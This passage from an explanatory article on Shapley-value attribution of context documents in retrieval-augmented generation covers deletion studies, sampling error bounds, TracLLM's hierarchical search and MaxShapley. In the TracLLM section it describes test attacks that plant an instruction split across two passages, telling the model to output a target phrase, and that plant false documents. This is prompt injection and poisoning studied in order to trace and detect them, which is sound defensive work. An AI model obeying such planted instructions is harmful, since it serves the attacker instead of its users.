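Jain and Vedam deleted two supporting passages, separately and together, in 51 HotpotQA questions. The average F1 score of the answers fell by 0.205 without one passage, 0.186 without the other, and 0.493 without both. These averages are weak evidence that the passages work together, because the joint drop was on average only 0.046 larger than the worse of the two single drops for the same question. So in most questions one passage accounted for nearly all of the effect, though not always the same one. In 13.7%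 of the questions, deleting either passage alone did no harm, but deleting both did. Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary, but they fit the pattern in the right-hand column, where one passage can replace the other.

### Searching long contexts

Exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the documents. Five documents have 32 subsets, and 20 documents have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes document values for each output token, describes exact computation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

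The usual alternative is to sample random orders. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound on the resulting error. If $v$ lies between 0 and $B$, then with $M$ random orders of $n$ sentences, the sampling error of every estimate is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

Chen and colleagues use 50 orders for about ten sentences, which gives an error bound of $0.49B$ at 95% confidence, almost half the full range. Real errors are probably much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of $0.05B$ would take about 4,800 orders. They can use many samples because they replace the language model with a small network trained to recognise supporting sentences. Their values therefore measure how useful each sentence is to that network, not how much it influenced an answer.

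TracLLM keeps the language model and narrows the search instead. To find five texts among 200, it splits them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats this until each group contains a single text. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, this search finds all the responsible texts if producing the output requires all of them or if any one is enough, provided the method may return at least as many texts as are responsible. The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as an output that requires one text and either of two others.

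TracLLM also changes how the increases from different orders are pooled. A Shapley value averages all of them, but TracLLM averages only the highest 20%, a top-k mean. In the Alice example, a document adds 1 if it arrives second and 0 if it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 0.5, while the average of its highest increases is 1. For the film review, averaging each word's two highest increases across the six orders gives 4.0, 3.8 and 0.6, the words' original scores. These add up to 8.4, so they no longer divide the pooled value among the words, but they are better for finding every word that could have produced a high maximum. On planted false passages, this change raised precision and recall by up to 12 points, from 0.78 to 0.90.

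For each text, TracLLM takes the highest of its scores from three versions of the search, which use Shapley values, deletion and single texts. To test joint evidence, Wang and colleagues planted one text that gave Bob's favourite phrase and another that told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. A second test split the attack between two false documents in a similar way. Each method had to name five texts:

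| Attack | Measure | One text at a time | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split instruction | Precision | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| | Recall | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Split false documents | Precision | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| | Recall | 0.36 | 0.91 |

When a method picks five texts and only two are responsible, its precision can't exceed 0.4. The limit was sometimes higher in this test because a planted instruction could run across two passages. TracLLM therefore did about as well as was possible on the test.

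On a set of long stories, TracLLM took 645 seconds per answer, while ordinary Shapley sampling with 20 orderings took 4,280 seconds and was about as accurate. AttnTrace, which uses attention, is much faster than either.

MaxShapley avoids rerunning the model. It was designed for paying publishers whose pages a search engine uses. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of its best scores on each point, so the runway calculation gives exact Shapley values for each point. On one set of two-step questions, the method used 5.4% of the tokens that the full calculation needed, and its top sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those that people had marked as relevant, where 1 is perfect agreement.

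This shares credit fairly among sources that repeat a fact, but the scores measure support, so a source can earn credit for a fact the model already knew. "Alice is taller than Charlie" is also a single key point, and neither document supports it alone. Patel and colleagues suggest giving extra value when several sources support the same point, but that wouldn't help when two documents support the answer only together.
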